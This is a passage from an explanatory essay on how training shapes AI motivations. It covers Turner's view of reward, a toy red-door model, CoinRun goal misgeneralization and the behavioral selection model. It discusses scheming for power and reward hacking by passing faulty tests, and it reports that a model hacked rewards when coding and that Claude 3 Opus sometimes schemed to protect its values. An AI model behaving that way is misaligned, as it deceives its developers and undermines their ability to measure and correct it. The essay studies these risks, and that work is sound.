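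Even an explicit objective may influence a system's behavior less than the word "objective" suggests. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for possible operating plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to fail its patients by picking a plan that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to pursue fewer lawsuits in clever ways, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical plans would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

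### Reward and the computations that earned it

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, starts from the update rule instead of a list of possible objectives. In reinforcement learning, reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to rewarded actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, uses Turner's example of a robot with a circuit that makes it reach for trash whenever trash appears in front of it. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training makes that circuit more influential. This can happen even if the robot doesn't represent the reward or a general goal of cleanliness.

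On this account, objectives develop from whatever the network was already computing when it did well. A network that learns to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls, so training will strengthen features that represent exits and walls. It doesn't need to represent where the computer stores the reward in memory. The network may therefore end up with many motivations, each active only in some contexts, rather than the single mesa-objective that premise 5 describes.

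A critic thought Turner was too quick to dismiss a model's lower loss as a reason to expect gradient descent to produce it over another model. The critic considered this a strong reason, even though the loss landscape could prevent gradient descent from reaching that model. In the critic's view, a system that understands the world well would often get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task. The critic also asked why Turner wasn't surprised that language models came to use the meanings of words, since gradient descent had to develop that ability from networks that lacked it.

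Turner answered that a lower loss may be a good reason to expect a result, but it doesn't explain what would cause it. He also said that language models are different, because supervised learning provides an exact gradient towards the right output. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine what it learns from. For example, an agent that has always earned rewards for raspberries might avoid a blueberry that would earn it a hundred times the reward, because it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries. Training would then never strengthen blueberry-seeking. Another reader found this implausible, since an agent able to foresee the change could also foresee the larger reward and would pursue it. Turner's example works only if the agent has already learned to value something other than the reward.

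The critic's point holds whenever small steps can reach the better model and the behaviour that scores better actually occurs during training. It doesn't apply when two objectives score the same, as in premise 5. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent), Carlsmith allows that the path may not matter if training favours some finished models strongly enough over others.

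### One ambiguity, different outcomes

Training can produce different objectives that score equally well, as in this small model of the red-door agent. Suppose the agent's attraction to an object is r if the object is red, plus d if it is a door. Every door in training is red, so the agent's attraction to each one is r + d. Training pushes this sum toward 1 by minimizing the loss (r + d − 1)². Any r and d that add up to 1 score perfectly, including those of a pure door-seeker (r = 0, d = 1) and a pure red-seeker (r = 1, d = 0).

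The slope is the same for r and d, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If earlier training left r at 0.6 and d at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and in a new maze the agent prefers a red object to a blue door. If r started at 0 and d at 0.6, the agent prefers the blue door. The training data and final loss are the same in both cases.

Suppose the doors in training are also wooden, tall and brightly lit, and the agent is attracted to each of these features too. Counting features would give the door itself a one-in-five chance of being what the agent pursues. But if d starts at 0.6 and the other four attractions start at zero, each of the five rises by 0.08. The attraction to doors ends at 0.68, compared with 0.32 for the four proxies together, so adding proxies has barely changed the result.

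The number of proxies matters more if all five attractions start at zero. Each then ends at 0.2, so a door with none of the other features attracts the agent only a fifth as much as the doors in training did. The strength of each signal also matters. If redness and doors are the only features and both attractions start at zero, a red signal twice as strong as the door signal supplies four fifths of the attraction after training.

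More than one objective fits the data, whether training is read as search or as local adjustment. But the probabilities from the search reading don't carry over to the local-adjustment reading, where the outcome depends on where the attractions started and how fast each one grew. One could calculate a new probability from how often training starts at each point, but it would be based on facts about training, not on the number of objectives that fit the data.

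### Why proxies may form first

The 2019 paper argues that the parts of a network's computation with few dependencies develop first, which helps predict where an objective is likely to start. A robot that aims to sweep dusty floors has to model how its movements affect the dust. A robot that sweeps in order to get clean floors also has to model how sweeping makes floors clean, and that extra part is of little use until the robot can sweep. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer to become good at pursuing proxies first and then, possibly, to become better aligned. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into such parts.

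Whether the later stage happens depends on how much error the proxy leaves. If sweeping always produces a clean floor in training, a robot whose only objective is to sweep already gets a perfect score, so the gradient doesn't push it towards a better objective. It does when sweeping sometimes fails, because some loss remains.

Language models may not follow this order. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay by Carlsmith, observes that these models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early, from human writing. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but learning the concept early makes the model more likely to develop motivations built around it. On the local account, this weakens the reason to expect cruder proxies first, because the model already has the parts a more accurate objective needs. Evolution had no comparable stage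 that could give early humans a concept of genetic fitness.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have observed this kind of ambiguity in a trained agent. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post describes an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. This kind of failure, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong thing, is called goal misgeneralization.

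Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The commenter thought this was evidence against the counting argument, because the agent learned the intended behaviour even though a vast number of strange policies would have fitted those few episodes without seeking the coin in other situations.

The red-door model behaves similarly. Suppose r is 0.8 and d is 0.2, and 2 per cent of the mazes now contain a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. The right attraction is 1 for the blue door and 0 for the red object. With a learning rate of 0.1, r falls to a tenth of its value in about 575 steps, while d rises towards 1. With 1 per cent of such mazes, this takes about twice as long, and with none, r never falls. A small share of informative examples can be enough because the other examples fit either objective equally well and so don't counteract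 them.

CoinRun is good evidence that ambiguous data can produce the wrong goal and that a few well-chosen examples can correct it. It is weaker evidence about premise 5 as a whole. An agent can move right by following a simple rule, so the result doesn't show that it searched or represented an objective. The fix also required the researchers to know which two things to separate. Byrnes added that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so their good behaviour is little evidence about a system that could behave well in training to serve an unrelated goal.

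### Several motivations, one training record

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to combine the two accounts. Their model treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions, and predicts that a pattern will gain influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For reinforcement learning, they describe three kinds of motivation that could fit training about equally well:

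| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or continued influence for itself | Reward is what training strengthens | Probably keep following whatever earns reward or influence |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | Doing well keeps it in use | Try to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrower drives | Each drive earns reward in its own context | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

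The motivation that developers intended may earn less reward than all three. If a coding test contains a mistake, a model that passes the faulty test gets more reward than one that writes the program the user wanted. Imperfect rewards therefore create pressure towards the wrong objective, and we can explain that pressure without counting objectives.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, applies this to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. A model might do this because it wants reward, wants to appear successful, has a scheming goal, or has picked up several narrow habits. A model that competently seeks reward might invent new ways of getting it as it becomes more capable, while one with narrow habits probably wouldn't. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that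 several other goals are also simple and need no unnecessary reasoning, which are the reasons people expect models to seek reward.

Some evidence supports Turner's suggestion that motivations can depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic study of a model that hacked rewards when coding but behaved well in chat. They also cite evidence that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed. These findings count against the assumption that a trained model must have one objective everywhere, but they don't show that context-dependent motivations would survive much more varied training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to favour broader motivations over time, because when a model has no habit that fits an unfamiliar task, a general motivation that leads to the rewarded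 action will gain influence.

Their account also allows the starting point of training to affect which motivation a model ends up with. When rewards are similar, they think one motivation could be favoured over another because of simplicity, speed, the number of scheming goals, or what the model learned from human text. They think current models still behave much as they did after learning from that text, even after reinforcement learning. Many models probably finish training without learning reward hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them.
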